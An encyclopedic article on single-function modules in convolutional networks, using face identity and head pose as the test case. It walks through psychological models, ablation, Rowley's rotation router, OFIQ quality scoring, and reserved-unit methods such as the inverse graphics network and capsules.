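# Single-function modules in convolutional networks: separating face identity from pose, and what modularity does for interpretability

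## What a single-function module is, and why faces are the usual test

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an artificial neural network used mainly on images. A single-function module is a part of such a network with a stated boundary, stated inputs and outputs, and one job. Engineers build most complicated things from parts like this, partly because a person can then examine one part without holding the whole in mind. Trained networks usually do not divide this neatly, because training adjusts all the weights together to improve the final output and does not confine any part of the network to a single job. Researchers who want networks that people can understand and check have therefore tried to produce modules deliberately. They have often tried this on faces, particularly with the two jobs of identifying the person and determining which way the head points.

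### From pixels to an answer

To a CNN a grey picture is a grid of brightness values. The first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. A 3×3 filter has nine weights. At each position the network multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by those weights, adds up the products and a constant b, and (in the commonest design) replaces a negative result with zero:

y(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(a, c) · x(i + a, j + c)), where a and c each run over −1, 0 and 1.

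The same nine weights apply at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. Each filter produces a grid that maps where its pattern occurs, and the next layer runs its own filters over the whole stack of maps. A pooling step between some layers shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 square. The last layer outputs weighted sums of the remaining values.

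In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a convolutional network, one to recognise facial expressions and the other to identify people. Both took grey images of 48×48 pixels and had 64 filters in the first layer, followed by three blocks of convolutional layers with pooling in between. They differed only in the last layer, which had 7 outputs in the expression version, one per expression, and 1,503 in the identity version, one per person. Each version was trained on labelled photographs, 64 at a time, by adjusting the weights to give the correct label a higher probability. On new photographs, the identity version named the right person 26.5% of the time, against 0.06% by chance, and the expression version was right 63.5% of the time, against 14.2% by chance. Each version's function came from its labels and the size of its last layer,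 since nothing in the design of the earlier layers was specific to people or expressions.

The middle layers are harder to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied individual units of InceptionV1, a CNN that classifies photographs. It found edge and curve detectors in the early layers and, built from these, detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later ones. One unit appears to respond to a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing, which is roughly what a face identifier needs to do for people. But another responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers could find no visual feature common to the three. A single unit therefore can't be relied on to have only one function, and most attempts at modules use something larger.

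### Four jobs with a face

*Face detection* takes a whole picture and returns the location of each face, usually as a box, or nothing if there is no face. The other jobs normally start from the cropped face.

*Pose estimation* takes the crop and returns the orientation of the head relative to the camera, usually as three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding up or down) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder).

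*Face verification* decides whether two images show the same person. A typical network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the system scores how similar the two lists are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a match as a score that reaches a threshold. In one of its tests, NIST used a threshold that had wrongly matched 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people. A higher threshold lowers that rate but rejects more true matches.

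*Face identification* takes one image and a gallery of N enrolled people, and returns the most likely candidates or none. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) measured this task. Identification is more prone to error than verification because each search makes many comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a false match rate of 0.00003 against a gallery of 100,000 strangers would produce at least one false match in about 95% of searches.

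A yaw of 20 degrees is a physical angle that anyone with a measuring rig can check, whereas the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning outside the network. They are useful only in comparison with another embedding from the same network.

### Why identity and pose make a hard pair

Identifying a face and estimating its pose both depend on the same pixels. When a head turns, the nose foreshortens, one cheek widens and the other disappears from view, so the image changes nearly everywhere. Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994) found in *Face Recognition* that changes of viewing direction and lighting almost always altered the image more than a change of person did.

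Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) describe the fuller version of the study in *Face Recognition*. They photographed 25 men without beards or glasses, tightly controlling lighting, viewpoint and expression. They then measured distances between pictures, in the simplest case by averaging the difference in brightness between corresponding pixels. A face counted as missed if its frontal picture was further from a picture of the same man turned by 34 degrees than from the frontal picture of some other man. With raw pixels, all 25 faces were missed. They also tried 107 ways of processing the images, including edge maps and filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex, and every one still missed more than half the faces. A smile caused no misses when they compared raw pixels over the whole face, so pose is a much larger disturbance than mild expression.

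In a related experiment with the same pictures, people identified upright faces in new views and lighting more than 97% of the time, so the images contain enough information for the task. The test was small, with 25 men and a single direction of turn, and halving the turn to 17 degrees cut the misses to 8% for the best methods. All 107 methods used fixed, hand-designed filters, so the result measures the difficulty of the problem but is little evidence of what a trained CNN can do. Pose remains a problem for later systems, and NIST notes that pitch relative to the camera affects most face recognition algorithms.

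Face identity and pose are a useful pair for testing single-function modules because each module should discard the information the other keeps. An identity module should give the same answer for a person at every angle, and a pose module should give the same answer for every person at a given angle. The two modules have to be separate but still work together, since a system can use the angle of a head to compare it with a frontal photograph.

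### Two routes, from psychology

The idea of processing identity separately from the other information in a face comes from research on people. In 1986 the psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young published a box-and-arrow model of face recognition. In their model, an early stage encodes the structure of the face. Separate components then analyse expression and the lip movements of speech, while another route handles identity. That route takes a description of the face that leaves out expression and matches it against "face recognition units" for the faces the viewer knows. A match gives access to what the viewer knows about the person, and then to the name.

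In *Faces, people and the brain*, Young (2018) argues that recognising identity and recognising expression must be separable at some level, because we need to recognise a friend whatever their expression and to recognise fear on anyone's face. He also recalls an argument by the vision scientist David Marr that he and Bruce had liked but did not cite. Marr argued, much as a software engineer would, that a large computation should consist of small, nearly independent processes, because otherwise a change to one part can have unintended effects throughout.

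Haxby, Hoffman and Gobbini (2000), in *The distributed human neural system for face perception*, tied a similar division to anatomy. They distinguished the invariant aspects of a face, which show who it is, from the changeable ones, such as gaze, expression and lip movement. On their account, a region of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, contributes more to processing invariant aspects, and a region of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side, contributes more to processing changeable ones, which is a difference of degree. Neither model includes a separate route for head pose. Pose fits most naturally with the changeable aspects, and some cells in the superior temporal sulcus of macaques respond to particular angles of the head, but extending the division between identity and expression to identity and pose is an analogy.

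The evidence for separate routes also turned out to be weaker than it first looked, in a way that matters for networks. Much of it came from patients with brain damage, some of whom can no longer recognise familiar faces (a condition called prosopagnosia) but still read expressions fairly well. This pattern alone proves little, because telling hundreds of faces apart may simply be the harder job and so the first to suffer from any damage. Ruling that out requires another patient with the opposite pattern. Psychologists call the pair a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one job and spares the other, while damage to a second part does the reverse.

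Bruce and Young thought in 1986 that they had found something close to a single-function module. Young now calls this partly a misrepresentation. His patient DR, who had damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, recognised familiar faces normally but had trouble with facial expressions, which looks like the missing half of the evidence that the brain processes identity and expression separately. But when Young and his colleagues tested her on one emotion at a time, she was normal on happiness and sadness and particularly poor on fear and anger. She had the same difficulty with fear and anger in people's voices, so "the module for facial expressions" does not correctly describe what she had lost.

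Brain imaging has since made the division between identity and expression even less clear. Schwartz and colleagues list studies in which researchers could read identity from activity in the superior temporal sulcus and expression from the fusiform region. Their own networks, trained on either identity or expression alone, also carried information about the other.

### Wiring and function

Modularity has no agreed definition. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, surveyed the uses of the word and found one shared idea, that a thing can be broken down into smaller things, along with other properties that vary by field. Some fields stress that modules interact little, while others stress that each module specialises. In neural networks, these are separate properties.

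A face network might have two parts that both receive the same cropped face. The pose part returns yaw, pitch and roll. The identity part also receives those three angles and returns an embedding. Each part is a module in the sense above, and the signal that passes between them, here the three angles, is their interface. This interface is narrow, so a person could read it, compare it with a measurement of the real head, or overwrite it by hand.

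A network has *structural modularity* when its connections are dense or strong within each part and few or weak between parts. The example network has it because only three numbers pass from one part to the other, which we can check without showing the network any faces. A network has *functional modularity* when each part supports one job, so that damaging the part harms that job and spares the others.

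The usual test of function is ablation, which means switching off part of the network and seeing which abilities suffer. Suppose the intact network estimates yaw to within 4 degrees and verifies 95% of face pairs correctly. Disabling half the filters in the identity part lowers verification accuracy to 60% but leaves the yaw error at 4 degrees. Restoring those filters and damaging the pose part instead raises the yaw error to 30 degrees but leaves verification accuracy at 95%. Together, these results would be a double dissociation, which is much easier to get in a network than in patients with brain damage because the experimenter chooses the damage.

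In this network, though, the second result is unlikely. The identity part uses the pose part's angles, so disabling the pose part will probably make verification worse, even if that part only estimates pose. An ablation result depends on what replaces the missing part, so one way around this problem is to give the identity part the true angles while the pose part is off. If verification recovers, the pose part was contributing only its angles. If it doesn't, the three numbers it produced carried something besides the true angles, perhaps only the pose part's systematic errors, which the identity part had adjusted to in training.

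Either kind of modularity could exist without the other. Two unconnected branches could each do some of both jobs. Ablation could show that a densely wired network has specialised parts, and some networks do specialise without being designed to.

### Understanding a network and verifying it

People want modules for two easily confused purposes, understanding a network and verifying it. *Understanding* a network means being able to predict what it will do and explain why. *Verifying* it means establishing, by proof or by testing, that it meets a stated requirement, such as "for any face turned less than 30 degrees, the yaw estimate is within 5 degrees of the truth". (This is unrelated to face verification, which compares two faces.) Testing covers only the inputs that someone tried, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set.

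A face recognition algorithm's accuracy can be measured without knowing how it works. The 2019 identification test by NIST used more than 30 million photographs of 14.4 million people. Developers submitted their algorithms as black boxes, and NIST does not describe how they work. A buyer can learn a good deal from the error rates about how the algorithms perform on similar photographs, but nothing about their mechanism.

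The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied are close to the reverse case. They offered seven lines of evidence that these units detect curves. When they rotated the images, one unit stopped firing as the next one started. They even used their understanding of the mechanism to set a replacement's weights by hand, and got similar behaviour. This is about as well as anyone understands a trained unit, yet they allowed that the units might, in rare cases, fire for some different kind of stimulus. A requirement that must hold "for any face" covers rare cases too, so people may understand a module well without having verified that it meets the requirement.

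### Four ways to get the parts

Researchers disagree about how to obtain modules. One approach is to build a separate network for each function and connect the networks through an interface that people can read. Another is to keep a single network and choose in advance which units carry pose and which carry identity. A third is to add some pressure during training that pushes the network to split itself into parts. A fourth is to let the functions share one network throughout and separate them afterwards, by finding the directions in its activations that carry each function.

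## Building separate networks for pose and identity

The most direct way to get a pose module and an identity module is to train two separate networks and pass the pose network's three angles to the identity network. The reasons for doing this are mostly practical.

Each network can learn from its own data, so no dataset needs both pose and identity labels. Pose labels come from a measuring rig or from computer-generated heads whose angles the programmer set, and identity labels are names. Each network also has its own test, which measures error in degrees for pose and in false and missed matches for identity. When the combined system starts failing on turned faces, an engineer can run the pose test first to find out whether the angles are wrong.

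An engineer can also replace the pose network alone, as long as the new one measures the same angles from the same zero. Replacing the identity network is more work, because the new one has to process every enrolled photograph again before anyone can compare embeddings. People can also read the signal between the two networks. If a border officer sees a yaw of 40 degrees next to a failed match, the turned head probably explains the failure, and the officer can ask the traveller to look at the camera.

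Some researchers have made a stronger claim, that separate networks also learn better. The early tests of it used something much simpler than faces.

### Learning what and where

Primates identify objects with one pathway through the visual cortex and process spatial information with another. In *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) built small networks to test whether separating the two tasks makes them easier to learn.

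Their pictures were 5×5 grids of cells, each on or off. Each picture showed one of nine shapes, made of five lit cells inside a 3×3 block, in one of nine positions, giving 81 pictures in all. The network had 25 inputs, one per cell, a middle layer of 18 "hidden" units, and 18 outputs, nine for the shape and nine for the position. In the unsplit design, every hidden unit connected to all 18 outputs. In the split designs, some hidden units connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs. *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) reuses the task and describes it in detail.

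The best split gave 14 hidden units to shape and 4 to position. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, describe its final error as "practically zero" and say that it performed much better than the unsplit network. Rueckl and colleagues were more guarded in their own summary, saying that splitting helped only under some circumstances and that both halves needed enough units. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, say the hidden units must be split "in the right proportion". Shape needs more units because it is harder to identify than position, since any given cell may be lit for almost any shape, depending on where the shape is.

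The usual explanation for the advantage is that splitting the network prevents interference between the two jobs. Suppose a weight feeds a hidden unit that both jobs use. On some picture, raising the weight by 0.03 would reduce the shape error, while lowering it by 0.02 would reduce the position error. Training adds the two corrections and raises the weight by 0.01, which helps shape less than it could and makes position worse. This can't happen in the split network, because each weight affects only one set of outputs. The split network is two networks that receive the same picture, so training them together gives the same weights as training them separately, provided the starting weights and the order of the pictures are the same.

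Splitting the network avoids interference but also gives up some flexibility. Di Ferdinando and colleagues count 774 weights in the unsplit network, while a split one has 612 because each hidden unit loses half its outgoing connections. The designer also has to decide in advance how many units to give each task.

It is easy to divide hidden units badly between tasks. Di Ferdinando and colleagues tried using simulated evolution to divide them between shape and position, with populations of 100 networks in which the best 20 reproduced. When the networks inherited both their wiring and their weights, the process failed. After 10,000 generations the total error was still about 40, nearly all of it on shape, and on average more hidden units served position than shape. According to the researchers, selection first favored networks that had mastered position, the easier task, and later mutations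 couldn't reassign the units to shape. When the networks inherited only their wiring and learned the weights by ordinary training, they averaged 12.2 units for shape, 4.7 for position and 1.1 for both, with a total error of 1.6.

Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) left the allocation to training in another way. Their system has several "expert" networks and a gating network that decides how much each expert contributes to the answer. *A neural model for multi-expert architectures* gives the general form of the rule:

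y = Σ gᵢ · fᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(β·sᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(β·sⱼ(x))

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and sᵢ(x) is the gating network's score for that expert. The exponentials turn the scores into shares gᵢ that are positive and add up to 1. A larger constant β brings the rule closer to winner-takes-all. With two experts scoring 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12 when β = 1, and 0.998 and 0.002 when β = 3.

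An expert with a share near zero has almost no effect on the output, so training hardly changes it. An expert that does well on some kind of input gains a larger share for that kind, so training on those inputs changes it more. Jacobs and Jordan describe this as a competition to learn the training patterns, with different networks learning different patterns. On the what-and-where task, one expert can learn the shape questions and another the position questions, so their weights no longer interfere. Bullinaria credits the design with faster learning, less forgetting and less interference. People can read the gate's shares, but they have to examine the trained system to find out which expert learned which task, since no one assigned the tasks.

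Bullinaria's own experiments are the best reason to doubt that separate networks generally learn better. He also simulated the evolution of a population of 200 learning networks, which inherited the number of hidden units connected to each set of outputs. He first trained them, as Rueckl and colleagues had trained theirs, to reduce the squared error of their outputs. The population started unsplit and soon evolved an almost complete split, close to the proportions that Rueckl and colleagues had found best. When he changed the error measure to cross-entropy, a common alternative, the population evolved a completely unsplit design and learned clearly better than the squared-error population had.

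The two measures differ most when an output is badly wrong. Suppose an output unit should be at 0.9 and is at 0.01. With squared error, the correction to the unit's input is proportional to (0.01 − 0.9) × 0.01 × (1 − 0.01), or about −0.009. With cross-entropy, the last two factors drop out and the correction is −0.89, about a hundred times larger. A network that can correct its mistakes this strongly may suffer less from conflicting signals. Bullinaria had already remarked that an efficient learning algorithm should be able to cope with the conflict anyway.

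He also doubled the hidden units to 36. Cross-entropy still favoured the unsplit design, but with squared error the results became erratic and could change with the random seed. All of these networks were tiny and learned only 81 pictures, so neither result transfers directly to a face network. But because the advantage in learning depended on a detail of the training method, the practical reasons are a better basis for choosing separate networks.

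### Turning the face upright

A face detector from the 1990s shows the practical reasons for using separate networks and some of the problems that follow. Earlier detectors found only upright faces. One fix was to rotate the image in steps and run the detector at each one, but this took 18 runs because the detector tolerated only about 10 degrees of tilt either way. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998), in *Rotation Invariant Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, trained another network, called a router, to estimate the angle first.

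The system examines the picture through a window of 20×20 pixels. It slides the window to every position, then shrinks the picture by a factor of 1.2 and repeats, so that large faces eventually fit the window too. Each window goes through these steps:

1. The system evens out the range of brightness and passes the 400 pixel values to the router.
2. The router, with 15 hidden units, returns 36 outputs, one for every 10 degrees of the circle. For a face at angle θ, the researchers trained the output for angle φ to equal cos(θ − φ).
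3. The system treats each output as an arrow pointing in its own direction, with a length equal to the output, and adds up the arrows. The direction of the sum is the estimated angle. An ordinary average would fail here, because the average of 350 degrees and 10 degrees is 180, when the right answer is 0.
4. The system turns the window back by that angle, so that any face in it should now be upright.
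5. After a correction for uneven lighting, two detector networks each decide whether the window contains an upright face. The system reports a face only where both agree.

The researchers trained the router only on pictures of faces. They marked the eyes, nose and mouth on 1,048 faces and made 15 randomly rotated copies of each. They trained the detectors on nearly upright faces and on non-faces, which they collected by running a partly trained detector on scenery and adding its mistakes to the training set.

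The researchers then tested the router and the detectors separately to see whether they would work together. The router's errors were usually within 10 degrees, and the detectors found over 90% of faces tilted by no more than that. In principle, separate modules should fit together this way, with the measured error of one within the measured tolerance of the other. The test was lenient because the researchers made its images from the training faces. It also covered only faces, and the first serious problem came from parts of images that weren't faces.

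They had two sets of photographs for the full system, one with 511 mostly upright faces and another with 223 mostly rotated ones.

| System | Upright set: faces found | False alarms | Rotated set: faces found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detectors, no router | 85.3% | 31 | 13.0% | 11 |
| Router, then original detectors | 81.6% | 293 | 85.7% | 119 |
| Router, then retrained detectors | 76.9% | 34 | 85.7% | 15 |
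| Retrained detectors at 18 angles, no router | 85.3% | 195 | 92.4% | 67 |

The router raised detection of rotated faces from 13.0% to 85.7%, but it also raised false alarms on the upright set from 31 to 293. Turning a patch of leaves or brick to the angle the router treats as upright makes it look more like a face, and the original detectors had not been trained on scenery rotated this way. Rowley and colleagues had expected the router's output for windows without faces to be meaningless but harmless, because a rotated non-face is still a non-face.

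So the researchers ran the scenery through the router too and trained new detectors on the result. False alarms fell about eightfold, to 49 over both sets, or roughly one for every 2.4 million windows. The new detectors were also less likely to classify a window as a face. This and the router's errors lowered the detection rate for faces within 10 degrees of upright from 88.0% with the original system to 77.2%. Over all 734 faces, the new system found 79.6%, compared with 63.4% for the original.

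Retraining also weakened one of the arguments for separate parts. The new detectors had learned from scenery as this particular router turned it. When a window contains a face, the angle means the same thing from any router, but for scenery it depends on how the router happened to be trained. A router with a smaller average error might therefore turn scenery differently, and someone would have to run the whole system again to check that false alarms stayed low.

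The system handles only roll. Rotating the image undoes roll almost exactly, but no operation that simple undoes yaw, because a head in profile hides half the face. For yaw, Rowley and colleagues tried five detectors, one each for the left and right profiles, the two half-profiles and the front view. The router passed on only its choice of detector, since there was no angle to undo. The preliminary system still missed many faces and raised many false alarms, which the researchers attributed partly to unusually uniform lighting in the training photographs.

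### Assembling a network for each question

Rowley's system passes every window through the same two stages. *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas et al., 2016) describes a system that arranges its modules differently depending on the input. The system answers questions about pictures, such as "What colour is the tie?" A parser analyses the grammar of the question and turns it into a plan, here roughly *describe colour (find tie)*. The system then builds a network that matches the plan from a stock of small modules.

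The *find* module for "tie" takes the features a CNN has computed from the picture and returns a map that should have high values where there is a tie. The *describe* module for "colour" takes that map, pools the image features in the marked area and returns an answer. Other modules shift the marked area, for a word like "above", or combine two maps into one. Answering "Is there a red shape above a circle?" would require a map for red, a map for circles shifted upwards, the overlap of the two, and a last module that turns the overlap into yes or no. The *find* module for "circle" has the same weights in every question that mentions a circle.

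These modules have names and pass on a signal that people can inspect, but they lack the other advantages of separate networks. They were trained only on questions, pictures and final answers. No one labelled where the tie was, so the *find* module has no data, test or error rate of its own. Somebody has to check the maps to find out whether such modules do what their names suggest.

### Scoring a passport photograph

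By contrast, most parts of current software for checking the quality of face photographs have measurable jobs. Open Face Image Quality (OFIQ) is a free program that rates how suitable a photograph is for face recognition. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) runs the project, and according to Tams (2023), the company secunet wrote the software. OFIQ is the reference implementation of the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5, meaning a working version of the computations that the standard describes. BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* explains that many algorithms came from drafts of the standard, and that work on the software led to changes in the drafts.

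ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2025) begins with computations that several measures need. They include finding the face, locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, aligning the face, marking which pixels are skin, hair or background, and estimating head pose. The quality components use the results. Some concern how the photograph was taken:

- whether the background and the lighting are uniform;
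- whether the picture is sharp, and whether its colours look natural;
- how much damage compression has done.

Other measures concern the person: whether there is exactly one face, whether the eyes are open and visible, whether the mouth is closed, and whether anything covers the face. Head pose has separate measures for yaw, pitch and roll.

The standard also has a unified quality score for the whole photograph, but it includes component scores because a single number doesn't show what to fix. The University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* makes this point about OFIQ, and Busch's *Face Image Quality Assessment* describes how the sitter or the operator can use the component scores to see what to change while the photograph is being taken. An instruction such as "Turn your head to the left" is possible only because one part of the program returns the head's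 yaw.

OFIQ 1.0 estimates head pose with 3DDFA-V2, a small CNN that fits a three-dimensional face model to the photograph, and takes the angles from the fitted model.

The developers chose the algorithm for each component separately. Stratmann (2023), of BSI, lists three criteria: accuracy in a NIST test, the amount of computation, and a suitable licence. The NIST test measures how well an algorithm detects one specific defect, such as a head that isn't facing forwards or an uneven background. Developers most often submitted measures of yaw, pitch, roll, open eyes, the distance between the eyes and the number of faces. NIST credits all the submitted algorithms with only "some success", but testing each defect separately makes it possible to identify weak components.

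That has already been useful. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and justice databases, acknowledges that the exposure measures give different results for different demographic groups. Researchers are developing new exposure algorithms for the next version of OFIQ. Because exposure has its own component, they can replace that component without changing the yaw estimate. If a single network had produced one overall score, they would first have had to discover that exposure was the problem.

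OFIQ doesn't identify anyone. Any company's face recognition network can process the photograph afterwards, and often the only link between pose and identity is a person or a gate that decides whether the photograph is good enough. That decision depends on both the angle and how much that angle harms recognition. *Pose Impact Estimation on Face Recognition using 3D-Aware Synthetic Data* (2023) measured this harm with 144,000 computer-generated images of 1,000 artificial people, each shown at many combinations of yaw and pitch, using both open-source and commercial recognition systems. The researchers then fitted a small regression model to predict quality from pose. On photographs from a separate head-pose dataset, the model predicted the effect of pose better than existing quality algorithms.

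This divides the job again, into estimating the angle of the head and judging how much that angle matters. The division seems sensible because a new recognition system may well change how much a given angle harms recognition, but not the angle itself, so only the small regression model would need refitting.

### Where to cut, and what to pass on

In the systems that work best as separate parts, the parts pass on quantities that someone can measure without using the network. For example, a person can measure a tilt with a protractor or see whether a mouth is closed. If the interface were in the middle of a trained network, someone testing the earlier part alone would have no outside standard to compare its output with.

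The usefulness of a pose estimate also depends on what the later stage can do with it. Rowley's design works for roll because the system can remove roll completely before the detectors start. If a pose network estimates a yaw of 60 degrees, the identity network still has to recognise someone from half a face. Knowing the angle can't recover the hidden half, though it can help the identity network choose what to compare or help an operator judge how far to trust a match.

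A narrow interface also loses information. Rowley's router had 36 outputs, which the system reduced to one angle. A clear face should produce one strong peak in those outputs, while a blurred face might produce two weak ones, but in both cases the next stage received a single angle with no measure of uncertainty. The length of the summed vector could perhaps have served as a measure of confidence. A narrow interface does not keep pose information out of the identity network either. If that network receives the cropped face as well as the three angles, it can infer pose from the pixels, and its embedding may encode pose even though a separate network estimates it.

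Once both networks work, the engineer has to decide whether to train them further. Leaving them as they are keeps each one's test valid, but the later network may then meet inputs unlike any in its training, as Rowley's original detectors did. Retraining only the later network fixes that and ties it to the earlier one. Training both together on the final error often improves the final result. The trouble is that nothing in the identity error requires the three numbers between the networks to remain angles. If a yaw reading that is 8 degrees too high happens to give better embeddings, training will move it there. The engineer can keep a pose term in the total:

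L = L(identity) + λ · L(pose)

A large λ keeps the numbers close to the true angles, and the identity network has to use them as they are. When λ = 0, the numbers can become anything that helps identity, so the label "yaw" on the interface describes only what the number originally represented.

Errors in the earlier network affect everything after it. Suppose a router is within tolerance for 90% of faces, and the detector finds 92% of those but only 20% of the rest. The system then finds 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 85% of all faces, although each network would score 90% or better on its own test. The detector's 92% has to be measured on the faces the router gets right. If it were measured on another set of upright faces, the estimate could be too high or too low, because a dark or blurred face is likely to be hard for both networks.

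Rowley's figures give a rough idea of how many faces are missed by relying on the router. With the same retrained detectors, trying all 18 angles found about 58 more of the 734 faces. The researchers attribute this to router errors, since a face is lost whenever the router is wrong, but an exhaustive search may still find it. Some of the gain may come from having 18 chances per window, which also raised false alarms from 49 to 262. A compromise would be to run the detectors on only the two or three angles the router rates most likely.

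OFIQ's components share their early stages, so an error there affects more than one component. If the program puts the landmarks in the wrong place, the scores for open eyes and for a closed mouth can both be wrong on the same photograph, and an operator may take them for two independent signs of a bad picture. NIST's tests of single defects won't reveal this, since they score each measure by itself. Detecting it would require a test of how often the components fail together, or a proof that covers the whole chain. At a border gate, at least, the remedy is easy, because the traveller is still there and the gate can take another photograph.

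## Reserving parts of one network for each function

A designer can reserve separate parts of one network for pose and identity by deciding before training which units will carry each. The early layers then process the image only once. Training can also push pose out of the identity units, which building separate networks does not do by itself. The hard part is getting the units to learn their assigned functions during training.

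### A code with a place for pose

In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) wanted a network that could work backwards from a picture of a face to the kind of short description a computer graphics program would use to draw it. Such a description has separate entries for the angle of the head, the direction of the light and the shape of the face.

Their network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input through a bottleneck. An encoder made of convolutional layers turns a 150×150 picture into a code of 200 numbers, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. In this variety, a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training minimises

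L = −log P(x | z) + KL(Q(z | x) ‖ P(z))

where x is the picture and z the code. The first term is large when the decoder redraws the picture badly. The second is large when the encoder's distribution for the code, Q, is far from a fixed distribution, P. Nothing in the formula refers to pose, so an ordinary network of this kind may spread the angle of the head over many of the 200 numbers.

Kulkarni and colleagues reserved the first of 200 numbers for yaw, the second for pitch and the third for the direction of the light. The other 197 were for everything else about the face, such as its shape, texture and expression. They rendered the training faces from a three-dimensional model, in about 12,000 batches of 20. Each yaw batch showed the same face 20 times under the same light, turned by different amounts. Other batches varied only the pitch or only the light, and a fourth kind showed 20 different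 faces in the same pose under the same light.

Training on a yaw batch works like this:

1. The encoder computes the 200 numbers for each of the 20 pictures.
2. For every number except the first, the system replaces the 20 separate values with their average. The researchers call this clamping.
3. The decoder redraws the 20 pictures from these codes, and the system measures the errors.
4. The system works backwards from the errors to find each number's gradient, meaning how a small change in that number would change the error. It keeps the gradient for the first number. For each of the others it substitutes the difference between the number and its batch average, divided by 100.
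5. The system uses these gradients to correct the encoder's weights.

After clamping, the decoder receives 20 codes that differ only in the first number, but it must draw 20 heads facing different ways, so the first number has to encode the yaw. The substitute gradients train the other numbers to stay constant as the head turns. Suppose the fiftieth number is 0.8 for one picture and averages 1.0 over the batch. Its substitute gradient is (0.8 − 1.0)/100, or −0.002, and because training moves against the gradient, the value rises towards 1.0. The researchers chose the divisor of 100 by experiment, since a stronger push could outweigh the goal of redrawing the picture. They also used ten batches of different faces for every yaw batch, because training 197 numbers takes longer than training one.

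The network learned from batches in which only one factor changed, without any angle labels, so *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) classes it as semi-supervised.

To test the reserved units, the researchers plotted each unit's output against the true angle for test pictures. They describe the predictions as reasonable but give no average error in degrees. The yaw unit's output also jumps at 0 degrees, where the face looks straight ahead as in a passport photograph, apparently because the encoder had learned to treat left-facing and right-facing heads separately. Converting this unit's output to yaw would therefore require a calibration curve with a break at 0 degrees.

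A person can also set a reserved unit by hand. When the researchers changed the yaw unit and left the other 199 units alone, the decoder redrew the same face at a new angle. They repeated this on an identical network with ordinary training, changing whichever unit varied most over a yaw batch, and the results were much worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because if the ordinary network spreads yaw over many units, changing one of them can't be expected to turn the head.

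In a second experiment, on pictures of 1,357 chairs, they reserved one unit for rotation. On about 150 chairs left out of training, the typical error was about 0.017 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network rotated some chairs smoothly but produced distinct pictures of others at only a few angles. The decoder also had to fill in hidden parts, and it added arms to one chair whose picture didn't show whether it had any.

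The faces were all computer-generated. The researchers did not test whether the remaining 197 numbers could identify anyone, so the experiment is better evidence for a pose module than for an identity module.

### Different neurons for person and view

A year earlier, Zhu, Luo and colleagues had tested identity directly, with real photographs, in *Deep Learning Multi-View Representation for Face Recognition* (2014). Their network, the multi-view perceptron, receives a face at one angle and draws the same person at another. Its main identity layer has 512 neurons, which compute their values from the input picture. Beside them are ten view neurons, which get random values and no input from the picture.

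Each training example consists of two photographs of one person and a label for the view in the second. The system tries about 20 random settings of the view neurons, keeps the one that best produces the second photograph and its label, and adjusts the weights for that setting. The first photograph doesn't indicate which view the network has to produce, so that information must come from the view neurons. The identity neurons have to supply the information about who the person is. Encoding the angle of the first photograph in the identity neurons does little to improve the output, since that angle doesn't determine the angle of the second.

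The researchers used MultiPIE, which has photographs of 337 people from 15 viewpoints under 20 kinds of lighting. They trained on 200 people and tested on the other 137, matching each test photograph against one frontal picture per person. Across all lighting conditions and with heads turned up to 60 degrees, matching with the identity neurons found the right person 79.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a CNN trained only to identify people. The closest competing method, at 74.8%, was trained to redraw faces from several viewpoints but had no view neurons.

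Other layers of the same network were less accurate. An earlier identity layer scored 61.5%, and the two layers after the view neurons join scored 72.6% and 62.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the main identity layer removing more of the input's pose than the earlier one, and to the later layers mixing pose back in. This explanation fits the scores, but the main layer's accuracy falls from 95.7% for frontal faces to about 60% at 60 degrees, so its output still depends heavily on pose.

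The system estimates the view of a new photograph by drawing the person at every possible view and picking the closest match. Its average error was 5.92 degrees, against 5.45 for a standard regression method designed for the purpose. This is respectable, but it requires running most of the network repeatedly. Nobody can read the pose of the input directly from the view neurons, as they could from a yaw unit.

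### Capsules

Geoffrey Hinton proposed reserving a small group of units, called a capsule, for each thing a network might detect. The capsule's outputs indicate both whether the thing is present and its pose. An ordinary CNN with pooling tends to discard a nose's position in order to recognise the nose anywhere. A nose capsule would keep the position, and a later capsule could use it to check that the nose is in the right place relative to the mouth.

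Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang built the first version in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011). Each capsule computed the probability that its feature was present and two numbers, x and y. The researchers gave the network an image and the size of a shift, and trained it to produce the shifted image. The network added the shift to every capsule's x and y before generating the output, so the output could be correct only if x and y behaved like coordinates. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that this method requires pairs of images, whereas their own network can learn from single images.

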